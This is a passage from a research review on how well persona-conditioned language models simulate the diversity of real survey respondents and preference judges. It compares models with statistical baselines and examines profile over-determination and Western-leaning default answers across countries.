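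All 100 simulated users in a group have the same profile, so the differences between them come from the randomness of the model and the prompt. The test shows whether these differences resemble those between real people who share a few demographic labels. Xiao and colleagues instead gave every user a different profile.

### Why simple frequency tables did better

Kumagae and Kaneko compared the models with three statistical methods that use the real answers of each group. The frequency method draws each answer separately, as in the example about heaven and God. A Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. A latent class model divides the group into two hidden types, each with its own answer frequencies. The table gives the coverage gap before and after a correction called calibration, and the off-support ratio before calibration.

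| Method | WVS gap | ANES gap | WVS gap, calibrated | ANES gap, calibrated | WVS off-support | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 1.150 | 1.232 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 1.126 | 1.178 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 1.145 | 1.217 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 1.137 | 1.194 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
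| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.140 | 1.202 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 1.147 | 1.198 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Answer frequencies | 1.158 | 1.250 | – | – | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | – | – | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Latent classes | 1.105 | 1.143 | – | – | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Every model had a larger coverage gap than the frequency method, although that method ignores all connections between a person's answers. The models did worse mainly because they got the frequencies of answers wrong. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between their answers to a question and the real ones was 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.10 or less for the frequency method.

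This comparison favors the statistical methods, because they were fitted to the same people whose answers they had to reproduce. But when the team fitted them to different people from the same groups, the frequency method's gap grew by less than 0.01. The method still beat every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which tied with it on the election survey.

Calibration changes just enough of the simulated answers to match the real frequencies for each question in each group. It removed about 30% to 50% of the models' excess over 1 and brought all six models below the frequency method. The models must therefore capture some of the connections between a person's answers, or they would have done no better than independent draws. They still did worse than the copula and the latent class model on both surveys. Calibration also needs answers from real members of each group, so it can't replace a survey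 of a group that nobody has surveyed.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 12B and Llama 3.3 70B gave a narrower range of answers than real people on both surveys. The other three models' answers drifted outside the human range on the election survey, but their off-support ratios were close to 1 on the values survey.

Contraction mainly reduces coverage of people with unusual views. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median distance instead of the 95th percentile, the three contracting models beat the frequency method in five of six comparisons. The typical real person had a close simulated counterpart. A developer who checks only typical users could therefore approve a panel that leaves out the people who disagree most with everyone else.

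### Larger models and more reasoning

On a smaller set of groups, the team tested two more expensive models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied how much GPT-5.4-nano reasoned before each answer.

| Method | WVS gap | WVS off-support | ANES gap | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 1.270 | 0.990 | 1.390 | 1.189 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, high reasoning | 1.213 | 0.917 | 1.253 | 1.020 |
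| GPT-5.4 | 1.199 | 0.692 | 1.262 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.829 | 1.356 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.238 | 0.692 | 1.250 | 0.763 |
| Answer frequencies | 1.161 | 0.991 | 1.266 | 1.108 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.040 | 0.947 | 1.086 | 0.991 |

The larger models usually had a smaller coverage gap, and on the election survey their gap was slightly smaller than the frequency method's. But their off-support ratios were much lower. They produced fewer implausible people and more typical ones. More reasoning had a similar but milder effect. GPT-5.4-nano improved most when the team first turned reasoning on, and further increases changed little.

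Changing the temperature moved the coverage gap by at most 0.033 for any model. Showing a model all of a simulated user's earlier answers, instead of up to three, helped more, reducing the gap in all 12 combinations of model and survey. In two of them, the model significantly outperformed the frequency method, but no model matched the copula under any setting.

### Why larger panels don't fill the gaps

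If a simulation missed some answers only because it had too few people, a larger panel would eventually cover them. Xiao and colleagues tested random subsets of 50 to 1,100 of their profiles. With larger subsets, coverage and dimension levelled off quickly for real people, while the models' figures grew slowly and remained far lower. They conclude that billion-profile collections such as PersonaHub would not solve the problem. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond 1,100 profiles, and the profiles in those collections also describe people in other ways.

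Kumagae and Kaneko simulated up to 10,000 users per group with each of three open-weight models. On the values survey, the models' coverage gaps fell from between 1.20 and 1.27 with 100 users to between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000. The frequency method reached 1.003. If the trend continued, lowering the models' gaps to 1 for a group of 100 real people would take roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated users, and probably more, because the improvement was already slowing.

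A ratio of 1 with so many simulated users would still not mean that they match human variety. The ratio compares them with 100 real people, and a panel of 10,000 real people would score well below 1 because a larger group almost always contains a closer match. The copula already reached 0.93 with 1,000 artificial respondents.

### Applying the measures to preference pairs

Both studies used questionnaires, and neither tested the GPT-6 models that appear in more recent survey work. Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose proprietary frontier models. It is therefore still unclear how well simulated judges of chatbot answers would cover the range of choices that real judges make, although the same measures could be used to find out. On preference pairs, Kumagae and Kaneko's distance between two people would be the share of pairs on which they chose differently.

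However, a small coverage gap doesn't guarantee that simulated users vary as much as real people. Suppose there are 100 preference pairs, each with one answer that 70% of people prefer, and each person's choices are independent across pairs. A panel of 100 simulated users who always choose the popular answer would have a coverage gap of only about 1.1, smaller than any uncalibrated model's gap on either survey. The gap would be this small because the real people in this example don't closely resemble each other either. The panel's off-support ratio would be about 0.5, which would reveal the contraction.

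The calculation also needs many people who have all judged the same long list of pairs, which neither PRISM nor Community Alignment was built to provide. The DICES raters all judged the same conversations, so their ratings could show whether simulated raters cover the range of human views on what is harmful, but not the range of views on which of two acceptable answers is better.

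## Which preference questions does a profile change, and which does it leave untouched?

A profile can reverse a model's answer to one question and have no visible effect on its answer to another. The effect is easier to predict if we know how much real people disagree about the question and whether the profile mentions its topic. Most of the evidence again comes from surveys, where researchers can compare many questions answered by the same people.

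### Most survey scores barely move

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* measured the effect of profiles on each of 31 World Values Survey questions, using data from 2,596 American respondents. Two open-weight chat models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered with and without each respondent's profile, covering more than 70,000 combinations of respondent and question. The profiles gave gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, but not party or ideology.

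The team scored the answers in two ways. One score is the share of answers that match the respondent's own. The other gives partial credit on the 22 questions with an ordered scale, so an answer one step off on a four-point scale earns two thirds of a point.

| | Exact matches | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.273 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no profile | 0.370 | 0.621 |
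| Llama-2-13B, profile | 0.366 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no profile | 0.391 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, profile | 0.398 | 0.627 |

Profiles made no significant difference to either model's overall scores. Scores on most questions were also close with and without a profile, and the largest changes were on a few questions. The paper names only one of these, confidence in the United Nations. With a profile, both models matched more respondents exactly on this question, but Llama's score with partial credit did not improve, so its remaining wrong answers must have been further off on average.

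The other 30 questions cover subjects such as trust in people of another religion, confidence in banks, immigration, worries about work, voting and forms of government. The paper discusses none of them individually, so it is better evidence of how few questions had answers that changed than of which ones did.

As with Ryan and colleagues' accuracy figures, similar scores don't prove that the answers stayed the same. It is also hard for a profile to improve exact-match scores. Suppose 65% of all respondents trust an institution, but only 55% of those in one occupation do. The best guess for a member of that occupation is still "trust", so knowing the occupation wouldn't improve the score of even a model that knew both percentages.

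Only the prompt with a profile tells the model that it is a survey respondent, so this role may account for some of the changes. The paper also lists one question as how important it is to have immigrants as neighbours, whereas the survey asked whether people would object to them. If the models saw the paper's wording, they answered a different question from the respondents.

### Human response variation as a predictor

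Some questions divide people much more than others, and Fröhling and colleagues tested whether this explains where profiles help. Earlier annotation studies had suggested that profiles might help less on divisive questions. Sarumi and colleagues (2024) and Brown and colleagues (2025), both cited by Fröhling and colleagues, found that models reproduce human labels best when annotators agree.

Fröhling and colleagues call the spread of people's answers to a question human response variation. For questions whose options have no order, such as a choice of party, they measure it by normalised entropy:

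$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$. Entropy ignores the distance between options, so for ordered scales the team uses a measure called dissention:

$$\mathrm{Dis} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2\left(1 - \frac{|X_i - \mu|}{d}\right)$$

$X_i$ is the position of option $i$ on the scale, $\mu$ is the average answer and $d$ is the distance between the two ends of the scale. If half of the respondents answer 1 and half answer 5 on a five-point scale, dissention is 1, its maximum. If half answer 2 and half answer 3, dissention is only 0.19. Normalised entropy is 0.43 in both cases. For a question with only two options, such as a preference pair, dissention and normalised entropy are equal. A 70 to 30 vote gives 0.88, close to the maximum, and a 90 to 10 vote gives 0.47.

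The test used the American and German samples of the World Values Survey and each country's own general social survey. From each of the four surveys, the team chose the ten questions whose answers varied least and the ten whose answers varied most, half of them with ordered answer options and half without. Nearly all Americans agreed that a man is not justified in beating his wife, which gave a dissention of 0.16. They split almost evenly on whether discrimination is the main reason for differences between Black and white Americans in jobs, income and housing, which gave an entropy of 0.9998.

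The researchers had six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answer as each respondent. Each profile consisted of the respondent's answers to five other questions from the same survey. The researchers tried six ways of choosing the five, including picking the answers that correlated most strongly with the target question and asking the model which would be most useful. They compared the distributions of simulated and real answers using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions match.

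With profiles, the models reproduced people's answers better on questions with high variation than on those with low variation, and without profiles the reverse was true. In the German general social survey, however, the Llama models without profiles did better on high-variation questions, and the Qwen models with some kinds of profile did better on low-variation ones. Averaged over all the questions, every way of choosing the profile gave better results than using no profile.

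### Would random answers show the same pattern?

Any source of variety would help on contested questions and hurt on settled ones, even if it had nothing to do with the people in the profiles. Suppose one panel always gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, and another flips a coin for every answer. These are their Jensen-Shannon distances from the real totals:

| Simulated panel | People split 50–50 | People split 95–5 |
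|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Coin flips | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The coin-flipping panel does better on the contested question and worse on the settled one, even though it has no information about anyone. Fröhling and colleagues found the same reversal with profiles. A control with randomly chosen profile details would help to separate the effect of useful information from that of mere variety, and they list it among the comparisons they left out.

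There is some evidence that the profiles' content mattered. Profiles built from the answers that correlated best with the target question gave better totals than profiles the models chose for themselves, and the methods differed more on contested questions. This isn't conclusive, because strongly correlated answers may also produce the most variety.

The low-variation questions also mix matters of moral consensus, such as whether terrorism is justifiable, with facts about people's lives, such as household size or hours of television watched. A model's accuracy at guessing household size is weak evidence of how it would judge a preference pair on which most people agree. The team tested only the questions with the most and least variation, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit of a profile grows steadily with disagreement.

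### Why the annotation studies point the other way

The two sets of findings can both be true if they concern different kinds of success. A model that always sides with the majority matches most annotators when they agree but only half of them when they split evenly, so studies that score individual labels will tend to find that models do best where people agree. Fröhling and colleagues scored the total for each answer, regardless of who gave it. On contested questions, a model may get individuals wrong most often, and a profile may also have the most room to improve the totals.

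The content of the profiles may explain why Fröhling and colleagues found a benefit and *Assessing the Reliability* found none. Both studies used the American sample of the World Values Survey, but *Assessing the Reliability* described people by demographic labels, while Fröhling and colleagues used their answers to related questions. Someone's opinion of immigrants' effect on unemployment probably predicts their other political opinions better than their age does.

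Hu and Collier reached a similar view of demographic and other background variables in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024). Fröhling and colleagues report that when Hu and Collier used regression to predict people's annotations from profile variables, the variables usually explained less than 10% of the variance. The language models in the study are now old, but this figure comes from people's annotations, so it doesn't depend on those models.

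Hu and Collier also expected profiles to help most where entropy was high but the standard deviation was low, meaning that people choose many different answers that lie close together. This only partly fits the result for high dissention, which is greatest when people split between the two ends of a scale. Entropy and dissention are not interchangeable predictors, and no one has yet compared them on the same preference judgments.

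### When the profile contains the answer

A profile can also move an answer too far. Suchecki and Florès studied this with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how strongly they identified with 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Suchecki and Florès then compared the models' answers with the person's own.

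They used a regression to find out how much of the variation in answers the profile could predict. The share it predicts, $R^2$, can be high simply because a model's answers hardly vary, so they adjusted it:

$$\mathrm{AEV} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of simulated answers}}{\text{variance of human answers}}$$

Absolute explained variance (AEV) is the variation in answers that the profile produces, divided by the total variation among real people. It averaged 0.192 for the real respondents, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the profile determines a simulated user's answer much more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's.

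Human answers are noisy, which makes them harder to predict than GPT-5-mini's, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suchecki and Florès calculate that more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise for people to be as predictable as the model.

The excess depends strongly on the question. The table's last column gives the profile item with the most weight in GPT-5-mini's answers and that item's share of the predictable variation.

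| Question | People, AEV | Gemini, AEV | GPT-5-mini, AEV | Leading profile item for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should children learn obedience above all? | 0.228 | 1.220 | 1.217 | Following rules, 67% |
| Does the country most need loyalty to its leaders? | 0.163 | 0.719 | 0.834 | Following rules, 29% |
| How interested are you in politics? | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.054 | Equal treatment, 13% |

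On obedience, the profile alone produced more variation among simulated users than the total variation among the real people, probably because one of the listed values almost restates the question. A simulated person who cares about following rules says that children should learn obedience, and one who doesn't says the opposite. Real people follow this logic much less consistently.

Other questions show the same tendency. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change and 54% in Gemini's, but only 25% in real people's. On whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but 14% in real people's, for whom country was the best predictor.

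Some excesses have a less obvious source. Gemini's AEV for whether most people can be trusted was 1.213, compared with 0.172 for people, although the profile has no item about trust in strangers.

Interest in politics is the main exception. The profile had no item on political interest, and 89% of GPT-5-mini's simulated users and 80% of Gemini's said they were "quite interested". Only 33% of real people did, while 20% said they were not at all interested, an answer the models gave 0.1% of the time. Suchecki and Florès did not run the models without a profile, so "quite interested" could be the default preference or an answer the models associate with taking part in a survey.

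Placing the list immediately before the question may have strengthened the values' effect. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order.

### Removing the items that matter most

To test whether these items caused the answers, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 profiles and ran GPT-5-mini again. About 53% of its answers changed, compared with 29.5% when it answered the same prompt twice. The variation that the profile explained fell by almost half. Replacing the items with "not recorded" had nearly the same effect, so the shorter prompt was not the main reason the answers changed.

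Removing the most influential items did not make simulated users' answers more varied. The share of simulated users who gave the most common answer to a question rose from 45% to 55% on average. In an earlier version of the experiment, which removed only the single most influential item, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

Answers to some questions depended almost entirely on a few profile details. Without household income, health and main activity, the profile explained only about a tenth as much variation in life satisfaction. On two questions about immigration, however, the profile explained somewhat more variation without the details on that subject, and openness to new experiences became the strongest predictor. Leaving the subject of a question out of a profile can make the answers depend more on another item, as well as make them more alike.

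Stronger dependence on the profile did not make the answers more accurate for individuals. Simulated answers correlated with the matched person's own answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.44 with the same profiles. The models had no such answers to learn from, but the gap shows that the profiles contained information the models did not use well.

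Preference pairs are open to the same problem, as the almost opposite verdicts for Itzhak and colleagues' invented beginner and advanced developer suggest.

### Roles and circumstances in frontier models

In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, GPT-5.6 Sol played 200 people from each of four professions screening the same patient record for a clinical trial. The simulated pharmacists prioritized medication compatibility, while the simulated molecular specialists wanted genetic confirmation.

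The team measured the link between profession and priority with Cramér's V, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when profession fully determines priority. It was 0.928 with profiles and 0.063 without. The lower figure is about what chance would produce with 800 reviews divided evenly among four professions, if reviewers had at most four priorities to choose from. The profiles clearly caused the differences between professions, but a value of 0.928 means that two pharmacists would rarely have different priorities. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash also showed a strong association.

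In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol simulated clients judging revisions to an engagement letter, which sets the terms between a firm and its client. Clients with profiles accepted a version with new payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than one with only the liability changes, while clients without profiles accepted it 15.5 points less often. A developer would have chosen a different letter depending on whether the clients had profiles. The two runs also assembled their prompts differently, so the reversal may not be entirely due to the profiles.

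These cases show that a profile can determine which option wins, but they don't show that using profiles makes the result more accurate. The paper presents its results as suggestions for what to test with people, not as validated predictions.

### Fact, style, politics, taste and moral dilemmas

The clearest distinction is between profiles that only label a person and profiles that state something closely related to the question. The table lists question types roughly from most to least affected. The order is tentative because no study has compared all five types with the same models and profiles.

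| Type of question | Labels that don't bear on the question | A related view or taste in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and social values | Little change in survey scores on most questions | Large, often exaggerated differences |
| Style of an answer | Inferred: small | Near reversal between invented coding users |
| Taste in designs and products | Small for visual designs, in indirect evidence | Inferred: large |
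| Moral dilemmas | Political leaning explains almost none of the variation | Inferred: large if the profile names the principle at stake |
| Fact and quality | Usually small for search results, with larger models | Inferred: small if one answer is clearly better |

The evidence on taste comes from Kuric and colleagues, and the evidence on moral dilemmas comes from Xiao and colleagues. A profile that names a moral principle has not been tested in the same way, but the results on obedience suggest that it could change a rating sharply. Labels such as age or region probably have little effect on style preferences because they predict individual tastes poorly, although a model might still apply a stereotype, such as one about older readers.

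Questions of fact and quality should be the most stable, but a role can interfere with them too. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, such as a cardiologist. Eight models did each task with and without the role, under the same checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required ending. With the role, every model's compliance with these instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, but a model judge scored seven of the eight higher on expert depth, by up to 20 points.

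Ji and colleagues tested only writing, so their result may not apply to judging. A model judging in the role of a cardiologist may notice a broken word limit even if it would break that limit in its own writing. But the result is a reason to check whether profiles change verdicts on preference pairs with an accepted right answer, where any new disagreement would be error rather than a difference in taste.

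For pairs without a right answer, a developer could use the removal experiment as a check by deleting the line in each profile that comes closest to the difference between the two answers, then running the judges again. If most of the disagreement disappears, it came from a preference the developer wrote into the profile, and the simulated users have added little information about what such people would choose.

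## Do simulated non-Western users give Western answers?

People in different countries answer many questions differently, so adding a country to a simulated user's profile should be an easy way to restore missing disagreement. Claims that simulated users stay Western whatever their country often combine three separate findings. First, the model's default preference can be closer to Western answers than to others. Second, naming a country can move the answer away from that default, but not far enough. Third, naming a country can move the answer to a stereotype of that country.

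### The first comparisons

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's chat models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each country, they compared the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose it. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

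The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the populations they most resembled. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

The team then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers generally became most similar to those of the named country, but some greatly exaggerated that country's views. About 31% of Russians, and as many Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when answering as a Russian. As a Russian, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42% of Russians had chosen it.

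*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) matched people instead of whole countries. The study paired 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey with 303 Americans from the same survey who had the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 questions as each person. For each pair, the study left out questions that the two real people had answered the same way, because these can't show whether a model distinguishes the two cultures.

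With partial credit for near misses, the models averaged 59 out of 100 for the Americans and 47 for the Egyptians. But the team scored each simulated Egyptian only against the real Egyptian, so a low score shows that the model was wrong about Egyptians, but not whether it gave American answers instead. Also comparing the simulated Egyptians with their American counterparts would have helped answer that question.

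### How to test for convergence

A convergence test needs two distances. One runs from the simulated people of a country to the real people of that country, and the other from the same simulated people to the default. If $G_c$ stands for the simulated answers, $H_c$ for the real ones and $D$ for the default, the simulation has converged on the default when

$$d(G_c, D) < d(G_c, H_c)$$

This doesn't show which side of the real answers the simulation is on. For that, we can calculate how much of the way from the default to the real average the simulated average has travelled:

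$$m_c = \frac{\bar{g}_c - \bar{d}}{\bar{h}_c - \bar{d}}$$

Suppose 80% of real people in a country agree with a statement and the model's default is 20%. A value of 0 means that naming the country had no effect, so the simulated average stayed at 20%. A value of 1 means that the simulated average is right, at 80%.

| Simulated people who agree | Distance to real people | Distance to default | $m_c$ | Result |
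|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 points | 20 points | 0.33 | Converged on the default |
| 65% | 15 points | 45 points | 0.75 | Moved too little |
| 95% | 15 points | 75 points | 1.25 | Moved too far |

On Durmus and colleagues' question about unmarried adults, the word "Russia" moved the share answering "morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, when it should have moved it to 31%. The shift was about 2.4 times as large as it should have been, since $m_c = (73.9 - 0.8)/(31 - 0.8) \approx 2.4$.

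Researchers can also compare simulated users' answers with those of real Americans instead of the model's default answers, but this only works on questions where the two countries differ. Russians and Americans answered "morally unacceptable" equally often, so the simulated Russians were equally far from both on this measure.

Comparing simulated answers with the model's default answers has a different weakness. Both come from the same model and may share tendencies, such as crowding around one point of the scale, that alone can make them look alike. Real Americans don't share these tendencies, so a careful test would also compare the simulated answers with real Americans' answers and report both results.

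### Whose answers is the default closest to?

Most of the early evidence came from models made by American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such models with ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. The researchers removed any general tendency to give high or low ratings, then compared each model's pattern of answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

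Models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents, whether or not they were made in China. On the survey questions, the models' similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, and being made in China changed this gap by only about 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, there was no sign that a model's origin affected the gap.

Haslett and colleagues also ran a check that other studies should copy, measuring how close the average answers of real Chinese people were to those of individual Chinese and American respondents. On the survey, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese respondents, as expected. On the moral questionnaire, it was slightly closer to Americans, possibly because the Americans resembled one another more. So part of a model's apparent American leaning on that questionnaire comes from the method, although the gap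 was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the real Chinese average. On the survey, five models refused to answer some items and were left out of the main comparison, which weakens that result.

Two other findings seem to contradict these results but are compatible with a shared American leaning, because a Chinese model can be more collectivist than an American one while both remain closer to American respondents. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and others in which two Chinese models expressed collectivist values and two American models expressed individualist ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites a benchmark of eight models in which those trained in the United States were less collectivist than those trained in China. The Liu study could not check for a shared American leaning because its only human sample was 30 Chinese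 students.

"Western" also covers several regions. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma-4-31B, when asked to answer as a typical human, fell among the Catholic European countries on a map of cultural values.

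In the most detailed comparison, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in each of 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios, such as laughing or flirting in a particular situation. More than 25,000 real participants had rated the same scenarios. When no society was named, three of the four models gave default ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States was second closest for the fourth. But when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their participants' ratings were to each model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. This suggests that the models' default ratings match their estimates for Americans better than they match Americans' actual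 ratings.

None of these studies used choices between chatbot answers. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who found that 21 models' answers to everyday prompts clustered in the secular, self-expressive part of the human range. But a model that writes secular answers could still recognise which answer a religious judge would choose.

### When a country name moves the answer too little

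Eriksson and colleagues also compared how much the models' estimates and the real averages varied across the 90 societies. For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates by that of the real averages. The four models' average ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49. Correcting for chance variation in the real averages raised them only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

The models also often misjudged which societies were more permissive. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, so for a typical scenario the estimates accounted for about a tenth or less of the real variation. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss cultural differences more explicitly when the behaviour is vulgar, which would give the models more to learn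 from.

A general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale doesn't explain the result, because within a single society the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did. However, the study asked the models for a society's average rating and never had them play individual residents, and they may answer differently in that role.

Haslett and colleagues tested the effect of a nationality label by telling models that they were Chinese or American. On the survey questions, a label that matched the respondent's country raised the similarity between their answers by about 0.04, much less than the 0.30 gap in favour of Americans. Abels and colleagues likewise found that answers for a named country moved towards that country's position on the map of cultural values but consistently fell short of it.

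### When it moves the answer to a stereotype

Simulated answers can exaggerate the differences between countries even when their averages shift only slightly. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 people per country with four open-weight models, using six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a personality test in three. It measured how much countries differ by taking the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used earlier in the report) between each country's answers and the average of all the countries' answers. It then expressed the simulated figure as a percentage of the real one.

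| Profile | Simulated difference between countries, as a share of the real one |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% |
| PersonaHub description, assigned to a country and expanded | 44% to 99% |
| Many demographic, personality and lifestyle attributes | 14% to 59% |

Giving only the country name exaggerated the differences between countries in every test, while the most detailed profiles flattened them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their design probably caused the flattening. They drew the detailed attributes from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans differed less in their beliefs and circumstances than real ones would.

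The two teams measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Eriksson and colleagues. Suppose answers in one country are spread over a five-point scale as 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and answers in another are the mirror image, so the averages are 2.5 and 3.5. If every simulated person in the first country answers 3 and every one in the second answers 4, the averages still differ by one point, but Chae and colleagues' measure comes out about 11 times too high because the two countries' simulated answers no longer overlap. A country label could therefore produce half the real difference in averages and several times the real difference in distributions. The teams also used different models and questions, which may account for part of the conflict.

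Chen and colleagues found that models can exaggerate the effect of country on people's answers, as well as the effect of politics. On the World Values Survey, country explained significantly more of the variation in answers from two Claude models and the larger of their Llama models than in answers from real people, for nearly all of the 32 question-country combinations.

The usual accuracy scores barely change when a model loses or exaggerates differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues moved every country's real answers 20% of the way towards the common average, only 62% of the original difference between countries remained, but the resulting error in each country was 0.5% of the models' typical error. On the World Values Survey, giving every country identical answers would have produced an error of only 9.3% of that typical error. The detailed profiles reduced the differences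 between countries most, but they often had the best accuracy scores.

Simulation can also reduce the spread of answers within a country more for non-Western countries than for Western ones. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models profiles of real respondents from 12 countries, including each person's religion, trust in others and position on the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on other questions from the survey, kept 70% to 87% of the standard deviation of human answers in Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. The Nigerian figure is uncertain because it comes from only six questions, and a family of smaller models showed only a small gap between Western and other countries. Still, even if a model's average answer for Nigeria were about right, that average would hide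 a simulated population in which almost everyone agreed.

### Does the prompt's language matter?

When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of the corresponding countries, although a prompt in the local language may bring out knowledge that an English one doesn't. Asked in Turkish whether governments should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, the model chose free speech, but 57% of Turkish respondents favoured allowing governments to intervene. When the team asked in English how a Turk would answer the same question, the model chose government intervention.

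AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language helped some models. These are their scores for simulated Egyptians:

| Model | English prompt | Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| AceGPT, a Llama-2 model with further training in Arabic and English | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama-2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| mT0-XXL, trained on many languages | 45.2 | 46.7 |

The improvements are small compared with the gap between Egyptians and Americans, for whom GPT-3.5 scored 66 in English. Llama-2 got worse, probably because it was trained on little Arabic. AceGPT improved for Egyptians when prompted in Arabic, but it scored 54.6 for Americans in English, compared with 63.9 for Llama-2.

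Recent frontier models show a similar modest gain when prompted in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test with such prompts for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlation between simulated and real differences among societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' underestimate of the size of those differences shrank by 22% to 69%, depending on the model. Every model still showed less variation between societies than real people do.

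Some of the added variation may come from the language rather than from knowledge of the society. To test this, the researchers paired each of four societies with each of four languages. The extra variation followed the real differences more closely than English answers did in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a good test case because participants in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real difference between the two countries in either language.

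Older studies disagree on whether language affects the answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT gave uniformly individualist answers to a 24-item questionnaire in five languages. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), which used a questionnaire from the same research tradition, reports values that differed notably between languages. Both findings can be right for the models tested. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) has a useful design, in which models play people from different countries in the local language, in English and in Chinese. Differences between countries within a single language can't come from the language.

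### Do the results survive rewording?

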